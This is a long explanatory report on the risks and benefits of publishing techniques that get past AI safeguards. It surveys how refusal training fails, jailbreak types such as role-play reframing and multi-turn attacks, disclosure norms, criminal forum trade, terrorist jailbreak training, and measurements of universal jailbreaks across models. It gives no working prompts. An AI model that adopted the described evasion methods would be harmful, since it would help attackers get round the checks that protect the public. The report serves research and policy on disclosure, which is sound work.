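# Publishing techniques that make AI models misbehave: the risk of malicious use and the debate over disclosure

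## What is the worry, and what kinds of technique does it concern?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reply in text to what users type, and increasingly they write software and operate other programs. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. An elicitation technique is any input, procedure or tool that brings out behaviour or abilities a model does not show in ordinary use. Some of these techniques get past these refusals, while others are used to measure what a model can do or to find unintended faults.

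Researchers publish techniques that make AI models misbehave so that other people can test their models and developers can fix the weaknesses. The worry is that people who want the misbehaviour, such as fraudsters, can use the same descriptions. Because they do not report which papers helped them, any harm from publication mostly goes unrecorded, while the benefits tend to leave a record, such as a fix or a better test.

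Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of scanning a codebase for security holes, which is routine work for a defender but can also be the first step of an attack.

This debate predates chatbots. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) traces the tension over attack tools in computer security back to the 1990s, and notes that the life sciences developed their own approach to research that others might use for biological warfare. But AI models can now do more once their restraints fail. By June 2026, the stakes were high enough that a reported weakness in one model, Claude Fable 5, led to its withdrawal from public use, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

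### How a model comes to refuse, and why the refusal can fail

A language model acquires its abilities and its refusals at different stages. The developer first trains it to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and the model learns much of what the collection contains, including chemistry and programming. The developer then turns it into an assistant with a much shorter round of training, which includes rewarding it for refusing requests the developer considers dangerous.

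Traditional refusal training teaches a model to answer safe requests fully and refuse unsafe ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) criticizes this approach because the decision depends on a request's apparent intent, so two requests for the same information can be treated differently. The paper proposes judging the answer instead, and rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy.

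Safeguards, in the broad sense, are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that developers use, meant to stop a model from helping with harm. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes several of them for lay readers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer loads into every conversation, usually out of the user's view. Monitoring lets the developer notice misuse and limit the offending user's access. Many companies add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. A classifier that lets every innocent request through will also let some dangerous ones through, so Anthropic sets the classifiers on Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this a safety margin.

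The layers help, but the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

Part of the reason is that refusal training changes what a model outputs far more than what it has learned. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model has less of it to reveal, but GovAI notes that this must be done before training. After that, the developer is mostly teaching the model when to refuse.

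Several experiments suggest that the holding back is a rather thin addition. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared models' replies to harmful and ordinary instructions and found that the replies to harmful ones resembled each other much more closely. Its interpretation is that refusal occupies a small, isolated corner of what a model can produce, which would make it easy to learn and also easy for later training to overwrite. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers retrained three code-writing models on harmful examples until they overwhelmingly complied with harmful requests. Simple statistical readers attached to the models' internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, the readings from the later layers stayed above 0.97. The models had kept the information that marks a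 request as harmful, and it no longer led to a refusal. (The researchers trained a fresh reader for each version of a model, so the result does not prove that the original safety mechanism survived intact.)

It is less clear how far this generalises. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reviews experiments in which researchers located the internal activity behind refusal and weakened it, and others in which safety behaviour depended heavily on the first few words of an answer. It warns that these findings hold for the models tested, and that nobody has shown that all safety-trained models share the same shallow structure. CNAS stresses a more general difficulty. A model learns the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, so the line is approximate and will be wrong in places. Better training data makes these errors rarer and changes where they occur.

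### Four kinds of technique

A jailbreak is an elicitation technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose a theatre trains its chatbot never to reveal the murderer in the current play. The chatbot politely refuses when a visitor asks outright, but if the visitor reframes the request by asking it to talk as a critic reviewing the last act, it gives the name, which it had all along. In *Explained*, Kumari lists some of the best-known approaches for a newspaper audience, including this kind of role-play, disguised wording, and slow approaches over many exchanges.

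Many jailbreaks work for only one request or a handful. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in an area, and some early ones worked across unrelated areas. Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find in some systems, though not steadily. CNAS reports that in January 2026 red-teamers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two tests were of different systems, so they do not show that defences got weaker.

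Other techniques are meant to draw out a model's full ability so that testers can measure it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, describes assessments of whether a model could assist with weapons of mass destruction, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research by itself. A tester who underestimates the model may clear it for release with safeguards that are too weak. For example, a model that must answer at once gets many long sums wrong, but it does much better with space to write out its working, a calculator and a second try. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute particularly big gains on complex reasoning to letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer. These techniques need not bypass any safeguard. The concern is that good advice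 on getting the best work out of a model also helps people who want to use it for harm.

A third line of work searches for odd or unwanted behaviour, often without the tester knowing beforehand what there is to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot. A user reports having passed out for a few seconds, and the chatbot suggests going to hospital. When the user objects that it was probably stress, the chatbot agrees. This fault appears under mild social pressure, without anyone defeating a safeguard or revealing a hidden skill, and a developer would want to know about it before patients do. Much of the searching is now automatic, and the operator chooses what to search for. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that write test inputs, look at the replies and use them to design the next test, with or without access to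 the model's internal workings.

Other techniques alter open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and change outside the developer's control. A schoolteacher could retrain one on nursery rhymes so that it answers every question in verse, but someone else could retrain it to stop refusing requests. Barez and colleagues similarly note that methods for editing individual facts inside a model can correct a false belief or plant one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the ability, and links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse. Nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer or force its user to install a fix.

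These kinds of technique overlap. An automated search for odd behaviour may turn up a jailbreak, and a tester may retrain a model to refuse fewer requests in order to measure what it can do. Most public debate about disclosure concerns jailbreaks, and its conclusions do not necessarily apply to other techniques. A developer can block a jailbreak after learning of it, but a general method for getting better answers may contain nothing to block.

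### From publication to harm

A publication can be alarming without being dangerous. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hazard (the type of harm, such as violent crime), the attack (the mechanism that induces a model to contribute to that harm) and the risk, which combines the likelihood of the harmful outcome with its severity. A striking demonstration shows that an attack exists, but several other things must also be true for it to lead to harm in the world, and each is an empirical question.

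1. Someone finds the technique. It matters how difficult this was, because if others would have found it within weeks, publication brings the harm forward by weeks and no more.

2. Someone describes it. Descriptions range from a bare statement that a weakness exists to text that a reader can copy. CNAS treats an openly published technique and an openly published prompt as different degrees of spread.

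3. A hostile actor learns of it from the publication. The actor may already have it from elsewhere. The researchers behind *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that resemble coercive relationships between people, reasoned along these lines when they decided to publish: jailbreaks already circulated freely among enthusiasts, and security researchers had more to gain from the analysis.

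4. The actor can repeat it. Doing so may take money, patience or skill with language models. Anthropic separates that skill from expertise in the harmful field itself, and a person can have plenty of one and none of the other.

5. The technique still works. Maple and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to eight open-weight models, and the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to about 19% on average. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The non-profit FAR.AI likewise reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on two models and none on two others.

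6. It unlocks something not otherwise available. Uplift is the usual name for what an attacker can do with a technique beyond what other available means already allow. A jailbroken model that helps to flood a website with traffic adds little, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* observes, when black-market services already sell such attacks.

7. The actor uses it and succeeds. A harmful answer on a screen has not yet hurt anyone. Kumari notes that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has broken into a company or stolen its data; that depends on what the model can reach and on the safeguards around it.

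Multiplying seven modest probabilities together does not show that the danger is negligible. Once a paper is out, the technique has already been discovered and described, and whether it still works on a given model is largely the same for every reader. The remaining four conditions differ from person to person, and a publication has many readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty hostile people might take an interest, and that each has an even chance of learning of the technique, of managing to repeat it, of gaining something new from it, and of using it. Each person then has a one in sixteen chance of meeting all four conditions, so about three of the fifty would succeed. If the developer has fixed the weakness in the only model they can reach, none of them would succeed.

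Real probabilities would not be so independent. An experienced hacker may find a technique easy to repeat and learn little from the answers, while a beginner with much to gain may never get it to work. Evidence on most of these conditions is patchy. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. In *The PPOu Framework*, a proposal for assessing the likelihood of malicious use, Goldstein and Sastry complain that it is often unclear whether people are misjudging, in either direction, how likely such use is and how bad it would be.

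### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and silence

A person who has found a technique must decide whom to tell, and when. Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a weakness immediately, even if nobody has fixed it. In computer security, its supporters wanted to force slow companies to act. Coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, means telling the affected developers first and publishing after a fix or after an agreed period, called an embargo. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that embargoes of a few months were the earlier norm in software, and that a coordination centre, CERT/CC, has brokered fixes between companies since 1988. Keeping silent can mean telling nobody, or telling only the developer under an agreement that forbids publication.

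These choices affect different conditions for harm. Full disclosure gives hostile readers a description while the technique still works, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has patched it. An embargo is meant to ensure that the technique has stopped working by the time they read about it. Silence keeps the description from them, but others can still find the same weakness independently, and it remains unfixed if the developer never hears of it. The usual case for an embargo is weaker with open-weight models, because the developer can repair the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

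## Do criminals and other hostile actors take up published techniques?

Criminals look for jailbreaks, sell them to each other and sometimes use them. Former members of one terrorist group say that its commanders had lessons in jailbreaking. On present evidence, almost none of this activity can be traced to a research paper. The methods mostly pass from person to person, and some are simple enough that people probably work them out for themselves.

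Counting talk, offers, attempts and harm together can overstate the problem. A person who asks on a forum whether anyone has broken the newest model is only talking. A jailbreak offered for a few dollars may not work or even exist. A buyer who tries one on a chatbot has made an attempt, but it may not cause harm. Talk is the easiest of these to study, and much easier than successful crimes, because much of it takes place in closed forums, messaging channels and markets where criminals trade tools and advice, and researchers can join these and copy the posts.

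### What researchers have measured on forums

In 2023, Lin and colleagues made some of the earliest measurements by studying 212 underground services that sold access to jailbroken language models. All of them relied on just eight systems. Some of the services worked, at least for basic jobs: the researchers used them to produce malicious code, fake websites and phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) review this work in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* and caution that models and safeguards have changed a great deal since. They also describe a study of 160 forum threads that found many attempts to jailbreak mainstream chatbots but very little successful use of chatbots made specially for crime.

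Their own study is far larger. Hughes and colleagues searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. One passing mention was enough to include a whole thread, so this figure is not a count of conversations about AI, let alone of crimes. Two researchers then closely read 3,203 of the threads, including 600 drawn at random. A language model had selected the rest as being about AI-assisted programming. The random threads mattered because the model's selection alone gave a misleading picture of what people on the forums mostly did with AI.

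The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in using "Dark AI", their name for chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, to learn hacking or build working tools. Threads about these chatbots were mostly requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and complaints that the tool could not produce usable code without a good deal of expert help. Some users were excited that a chatbot would discuss illegal topics at all, but the conversations they pasted in were very general. WormGPT, one of the best-known of these products, came up in fewer than 25 threads at any one time.

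Interest in Dark AI fell from early 2024, and discussion of jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. Jailbreaking went well at first, but after late 2024 users became frustrated because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was easier to jailbreak than the American ones. Discussion then moved to open-weight models, on which well-established jailbreaks keep working, but these models are generally weaker and slower and need expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise scornful of the AI industry's claims, concluded that safeguards do make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime at scale.

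If a jailbreak for a model hosted on the developer's servers works for only a few days, a paper published months later will often describe something that no longer works on that model. But a paper can also explain a general method that readers can use to write new prompts as the old ones fail.

Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do. People who have found a profitable use for AI have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the study covers the ordinary underground rather than organised crime groups or governments. On the first point, Hughes and colleagues reply that these forums reward boasting. Anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable method would gain status and customers, so large gains from AI should have left more evidence. The researchers did find such evidence where AI had changed the business, as in mass-produced websites that earn advertising money. Their argument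 seems persuasive for low-level crime but much less so for a disciplined group that sells nothing and does not seek status among strangers.

### What is for sale

Some of the products are ordinary models under a new name. In 2024, people who said they had built one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" (Hughes and colleagues altered the wording slightly to protect the posters). The posters named the freely available model it ran on, and added that anyone could get equal or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT itself. They were complaining about press coverage at the time, so they had a motive to make their product sound trivial, but the more critical forum members had been saying the same thing for a while.

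Other advertised products do not exist. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, tried to buy access to FraudGPT, whose seller claimed it could write undetectable malware, among many other features. After much negotiation, the seller supplied a username and password that did not work, then asked the researchers to pay in cryptocurrency for a way to bypass the login page. Several other people told the researchers that the seller had cheated them too. A count of criminal AI services based on advertisements would have included FraudGPT.

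The original WormGPT has closed, but a copycat under the same name costs $15 or $50 a month, according to *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review of forum posts by the security company ReliaQuest. The review found that criminals now put less effort into building special models than into getting more out of existing ones. Sellers offer jailbreak prompts for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, cheap premium accounts, and lists that rank "uncensored" open-weight models, which answer without refusing. One forum user, replying to complaints about refusals, said that the GPT models had become more censored with each update and had been unusable for a long time.

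A buyer may also avoid the safeguards without any jailbreak. Some developers give vetted security professionals accounts with looser restrictions for legitimate work such as testing a network. After the release of Fable 5, a user argued on a forum that such accounts were the only stable option, because even the smartest model was useless to them with its restrictions. Others asked where to get one. A seller then advertised these accounts at $140, and raised the price in stages to $600. ReliaQuest could not fully verify that he had any to sell. If he did, his customers were relying on failed vetting or theft, and decisions about publishing techniques would not have affected them.

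Sophos' *AI in the underground* adds that personas new to the underground were selling API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's model and charge the use to an account. From the beginning of January 2026, its researchers also saw more offers to hire or work with people who could use AI on others' behalf, including several advertisements for prompt engineers, who specialise in wording requests to a model. This may mean that jailbreaking has become too difficult for the average criminal, or equally that criminals have found enough use for AI to pay for help. The advertisements do not show that anyone took the job.

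Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, because they sell protection against these threats. That is a good reason to discount the companies' more dramatic language, but Sophos and ReliaQuest also report things that do not help their sales. Sophos says that it has not validated many of the claims it quotes, and that only a limited number of criminals have so far built generative AI into their tools for deceiving people. ReliaQuest says that imperfect safeguards are still worth having because they push criminals towards weaker models. The companies and the academics agree about the shift from special criminal chatbots to mainstream and open-weight models, although they looked at different posts and for different reasons.

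### Fable 5 within a day

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The next day, a Russian-speaking user of the forum ReHub claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and used its weak points to get round restrictions on information security topics. He posted a demonstration, the complete jailbreak file and an explanation. The *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, another security company, describes the post but does not confirm that the method worked.

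There are several reasons to be cautious about this claim. A system prompt is only one layer of defence, and reading it would not by itself switch off Fable 5's safety classifiers. The claim also concerns only one subject area. Bold claims are also easy to make. The day before the launch, someone on the messaging service Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models. ZeroFox looked for Telegram offers for Fable 5 and found none, though a user of another forum said that jailbreak prompts for language models were on sale there at low prices. ZeroFox also does not link the forum post to the weakness that led to the model's withdrawal a few days later.

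If the claim was true, the user did not copy the technique from a paper about Fable 5, because nobody had had time to write one. He could have adapted an older method he had read about, or experimented until something worked. He then published the technique at once with instructions, as a supporter of full disclosure would, so criminals who wanted it did not have to wait for a researcher to publish it.

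### Crimes with victims

The most complete case, linking a technique to the people it harmed, involves a group called Storm-2139. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the group took exposed account credentials and built tools that bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. It sold the tools and account access with detailed instructions for making intimate images of celebrities without their consent, so customers needed no skill of their own. GNET traces the crime to the exposed credentials and the group's own tools, and does not mention any published technique.

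The Cambridge archive contains a similar trade on a smaller scale. In 2023 a forum user offered to turn photographs of women into nude images, at $1 for one picture or $75 for ninety. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of such services could roughly measure how well safeguards work, since customers pay only for what they cannot easily do themselves. They contrast this trade with early 2026, when the image generator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused far wider harm by letting untrained users make sexualised pictures of real people in large numbers with hardly any technique.

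The evidence on computer break-ins is harder to interpret. Anthropic has reported that cyber-espionage groups used its coding assistant, mainly to run common open-source tools on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues mention a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate, and they share its doubt that AI made much difference. Sophos describes a post by the administrator of ReHub about an attacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks, stole data, and tried to get further information from ChatGPT. Members then discussed the post. They learned of the idea through a news story about misuse, which restrictions on research papers would not prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, but they do not describe the crimes.

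People can use a chatbot in connection with a harmful act without jailbreaking it. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed classmates at school after writing a manifesto with the help of ChatGPT, according to the German broadcaster DW. A model might well help with angry political writing if the request gives no sign of what the writer plans to do. A case counts as evidence about published techniques only if there is at least some sign that the person met a safeguard and got past it.

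### Lessons in Boko Haram's camps

The strongest claim of that kind concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria that has split into two rival factions. It comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study in detail. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026.

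The former members said that both factions had used several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. In the faction aligned with Islamic State, foreign operatives visited the camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak the chatbots. Around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The Greek news site Dnews reports in *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* that a former commander remembered senior men gathering in a room while the trainers showed them on a big screen how it worked. The rival faction was trained separately, through other jihadist contacts.

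Both factions then set up special units to query the models. These units had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, although a commander quoted by Dnews described one with 23. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up the chain of command. When a model refused, trained users asked the outside trainers for help or switched to another account. They also disguised requests as legitimate projects, according to *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the New York Times.

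The former members said that the attempts often succeeded, and that advice from AI had made their explosives more powerful and taught them to attack in smaller, better-coordinated groups. Juelich did not measure how much the AI contributed, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. In her words, quoted by ADF Magazine, users "have successfully circumvented some safeguards", but she did not assess whether the same tactics would defeat the newest ones. The AI companies' replies, reported by Aleke, do not contradict the former members. OpenAI said that the fighters had violated its policies, while Google and Anthropic said that their models had protections designed to refuse dangerous requests.

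Some of the use probably required no jailbreak. After a trench stopped an assault on a military base, fighters asked a chatbot how to jump their motorcycles over such an obstacle, and gave it the type of motorcycle and the distance. A stunt rider could ask the same question. A former commander said the idea for the jump had come from a film.

Interviews like these have obvious weaknesses. The speakers were recalling events from months or years before, and a fighter who saw a bigger explosion could not be sure the chatbot was responsible. But members of two hostile factions gave similar accounts of training they had received through different contacts, which would be unlikely if they had invented it. The study also partly answers a common complaint, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* from the Washington think tank CSIS, that claims about AI and terrorism often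 rest on "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Juelich's interviews provide testimony of use, though they cannot show how much it achieved.

The report behind these accounts also infers that similar training has probably reached other branches of Islamic State, since the organisation spreads technical skills across its provinces. This is plausible but rests on how the network usually operates, not on any observed training elsewhere. Separately, researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a technical forum that supports Islamic State and saw participants teach each other how to get round AI safeguards, according to Dnews, which drew on material that Al Jazeera had obtained.

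### Where the methods come from

None of these cases shows a criminal or terrorist taking a jailbreak from a research paper. In the Cambridge archive, Hughes and colleagues found many people asking for and sharing jailbreaks, but no notable discussion of the complex prompt attacks common in the academic literature. They compare such laboratory work to Rowhammer, a technically impressive attack on computer memory that criminals hardly use. Criminals mostly want something cheap that works today, and methods that require an experienced team and a well-equipped laboratory rarely meet that need.

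The absence of papers from criminal forums is weaker evidence than it seems that criminals don't use published techniques, because forum users do not cite their sources. A researcher might publish a method, an enthusiast might turn it into a short prompt and post it on X, and a stranger might copy the prompt to a criminal forum. The criminals who used it would never have heard of the paper, and anyone studying the forum would see a tip from another user. The history of computer crime gives some reason to expect this. According to Hughes and colleagues, new types of attack mostly come from universities, companies and government agencies, and rarely from the criminal underground, but criminals are good at adapting them.

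The best-documented way hostile actors get these techniques is by copying other users. Forum members swap prompts, sellers resell them, and instructors brought the knowledge to Boko Haram through the same channels that, in Juelich's view, had long spread weapons and drone skills. Nobody has established where the instructors learned it. Public social media posts probably supply some of what is shared, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X. But there is no documented case of a particular post leading to a particular crime.

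Hostile actors also seem likely, in many cases, to come up with these techniques on their own. One forum user described jailbreaking as "just social engineering except its AI", meaning that it resembles talking a person into giving something away, which fraudsters did for a living long before chatbots existed. A bomb-maker who tells a chatbot that his question is for a legitimate project does not need a paper to think of such an ordinary lie.

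Published work plays a clearer role when people alter open-weight models. Cisco Talos notes that researchers have published methods for removing the refusals from existing models, and that criminals use uncensored models, some of which anyone can download and run with common software. It does not show which of these models were made using which paper. Hughes and colleagues cite a study of communities that trade in images of child sexual abuse, whose members retrain models with low-rank adaptation, a method that adapts a model quickly on ordinary home computers. Low-rank adaptation is a public technique with many legitimate uses. It is not a jailbreak, and its inventors had no weakness to report.

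Finished tools spread in the same way. In April 2026, according to Sophos, a forum user recommended Metatron, a free AI assistant for testing network security, and encouraged others to think about malicious uses for legitimate software. The link to a publication is certain in this case because the tool was openly available online. It is unknown whether anyone on the forum used it to do harm.

Developers probably hold much of the missing evidence, because they can see what people type into the models they host. A developer could compare prompts from accounts it has banned for misuse with published prompts and methods, and check which came first. A match alone would prove little, since two people can find the same trick independently, but a sharp rise in a method's use in the weeks after a paper appeared would be much stronger evidence of copying. Outsiders cannot currently make this comparison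 because AI companies and security firms generally do not release the data behind their reports, as Hughes and colleagues point out. The comparison would also miss open-weight models, which many of the forum users say they have moved to.

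## How much does a published technique add to what attackers can already do?

The harm from a publication is the difference between the harm attackers do once it is out and the harm they would have done without it. Suppose a fraudster uses a paper's method to make a chatbot write an email that impersonates a bank. If he would otherwise have got an equally convincing email from another chatbot, the paper did not add to his victims' losses. But if he would have needed another week to get the email without the paper, it gave him an extra week to defraud people.

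A published technique gives a single attacker an uplift of J − A, where J is what the attacker can achieve with the newly jailbroken model and A is what they would have achieved without the technique. If A is at least as large as J, the uplift is zero. A may be less than the best existing alternative would allow, because people give up or do not know where to look. The alternatives include the same model, if the attacker could have jailbroken it with an older technique.

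### What older techniques can still do

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much published techniques help attackers against four leading closed models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, inventing a few and taking the rest from papers, code repositories, social media and forums. Some blocks carry the harmful request, while others make a refusal less likely or change the form of the text. The researchers expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts, so they usually wrote new versions based on the same ideas instead of copying the prompts word for word. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the ingredients of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

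The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by choosing blocks that tend to work. The researchers tried every attack on a small sample of harmful requests, then tested the promising attacks in two larger rounds. The last round had 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful aim, and the other half asked for technical details with little use except to do harm. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one area.

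| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one area. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more effectively. Someone who wants dangerous help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore gains little from one more published jailbreak, because a collection of old ones is enough. The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

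The results of zero are harder to interpret. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the possible combinations work, but with 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which they describe as costlier but particularly effective against the best-defended models. And a test built mostly from public techniques is weak evidence about a new one. In June, a month before the test, a reported weakness had led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

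The researchers also did not measure uplift directly. Three automated judges checked whether an answer was relevant, specific and compliant, but nobody checked whether it was correct or would have helped a real attacker. On 600 examples labelled by humans, the judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

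Judging publications one at a time can miss their combined effect. Most of the jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 would probably still work if any one of the 67 building blocks were removed, so each publication behind them looks harmless by itself. If none of the building blocks existed, an attacker would have to start from nothing. Asking what one paper adds to the others makes sense for a researcher deciding about that paper, but a conference setting a rule for hundreds of future papers should ask what they would add together. Even then, the rule would not cover techniques from forums and chat servers, which no conference controls and which supplied part of FAR.AI's collection.

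### Closed models with weaker safeguards

If Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can try it on Grok, as Timm and colleagues themselves conclude. This makes the least protected capable model important for everyone's security. Former members of Boko Haram described using at least five chatbots, so one company's refusal would not necessarily have stopped them.

Other tests have found a similar spread. In May 2026, Cisco researchers tested 15 closed models from five companies, including in conversations where the attacker could rephrase a request after a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), these longer attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the most resistant model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and 88% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on roughly halved the success rate.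 The rates for Anthropic's models were between 11% and 16%. These figures count individual successes, which are much easier to get than universal jailbreaks. Several of the models now have successors.

An attacker who switches to a model that is easier to jailbreak loses something only if that model is worse at the task, which it need not be. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that scores on ability tests accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A very capable model can have poor safeguards, and their strength at a given time depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into them.

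### Open-weight models

*aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests, gave two of the Qwen3.5 open-weight models more than 99 points out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, higher than any closed model tested. This resistance matters for a company that runs Qwen unaltered in a customer service chat, but it doesn't stop someone who alters the model's files. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise says in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

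What attackers can do with open-weight models depends mainly on how capable the models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the open models are much cheaper to run and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

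A gap of a few months can still be large in practice. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3, then about to become an open-weight model, significantly below the newest closed models. One test used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The worst outcome in this test is making the browser run whatever code an attacker wants. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

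This comparison comes unusually close to measuring J − A directly. A perfect jailbreak would give an attacker roughly the capability the testers had with the safeguards off. Without one, the attacker could have had roughly what Kimi K3 offered. The difference was large for this task in July 2026, but it would have been much smaller for easier work. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive tasks without objecting, so nobody needed a jailbreak for tasks it could do.

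The security company Irregular found a narrower gap when it compared GLM-5.2 with somewhat older closed models. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rated the model roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though less reliable. GLM-5.2 showed comparable technical depth on short, well-defined tasks, but in open-ended research it made credible progress without completing anything. If this is right, a published jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro adds little to cyberattacks, both because old techniques already work on that model and because a free model without enforceable safeguards can do many of the same things.

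The gap has also kept changing. In August 2026 Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, announced that it would hold back the files of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai has some reason to make its model sound impressive, but such targeted training could close a gap in one area faster than general progress would.

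These comparisons are mostly about computer security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models in overall ability. But overall ability is a poor guide to how much a model would help an attacker make a biological weapon, which also requires materials and laboratory skill. A lag measured in one dangerous area should not be assumed to hold in another without testing.

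### Search engines and existing tools

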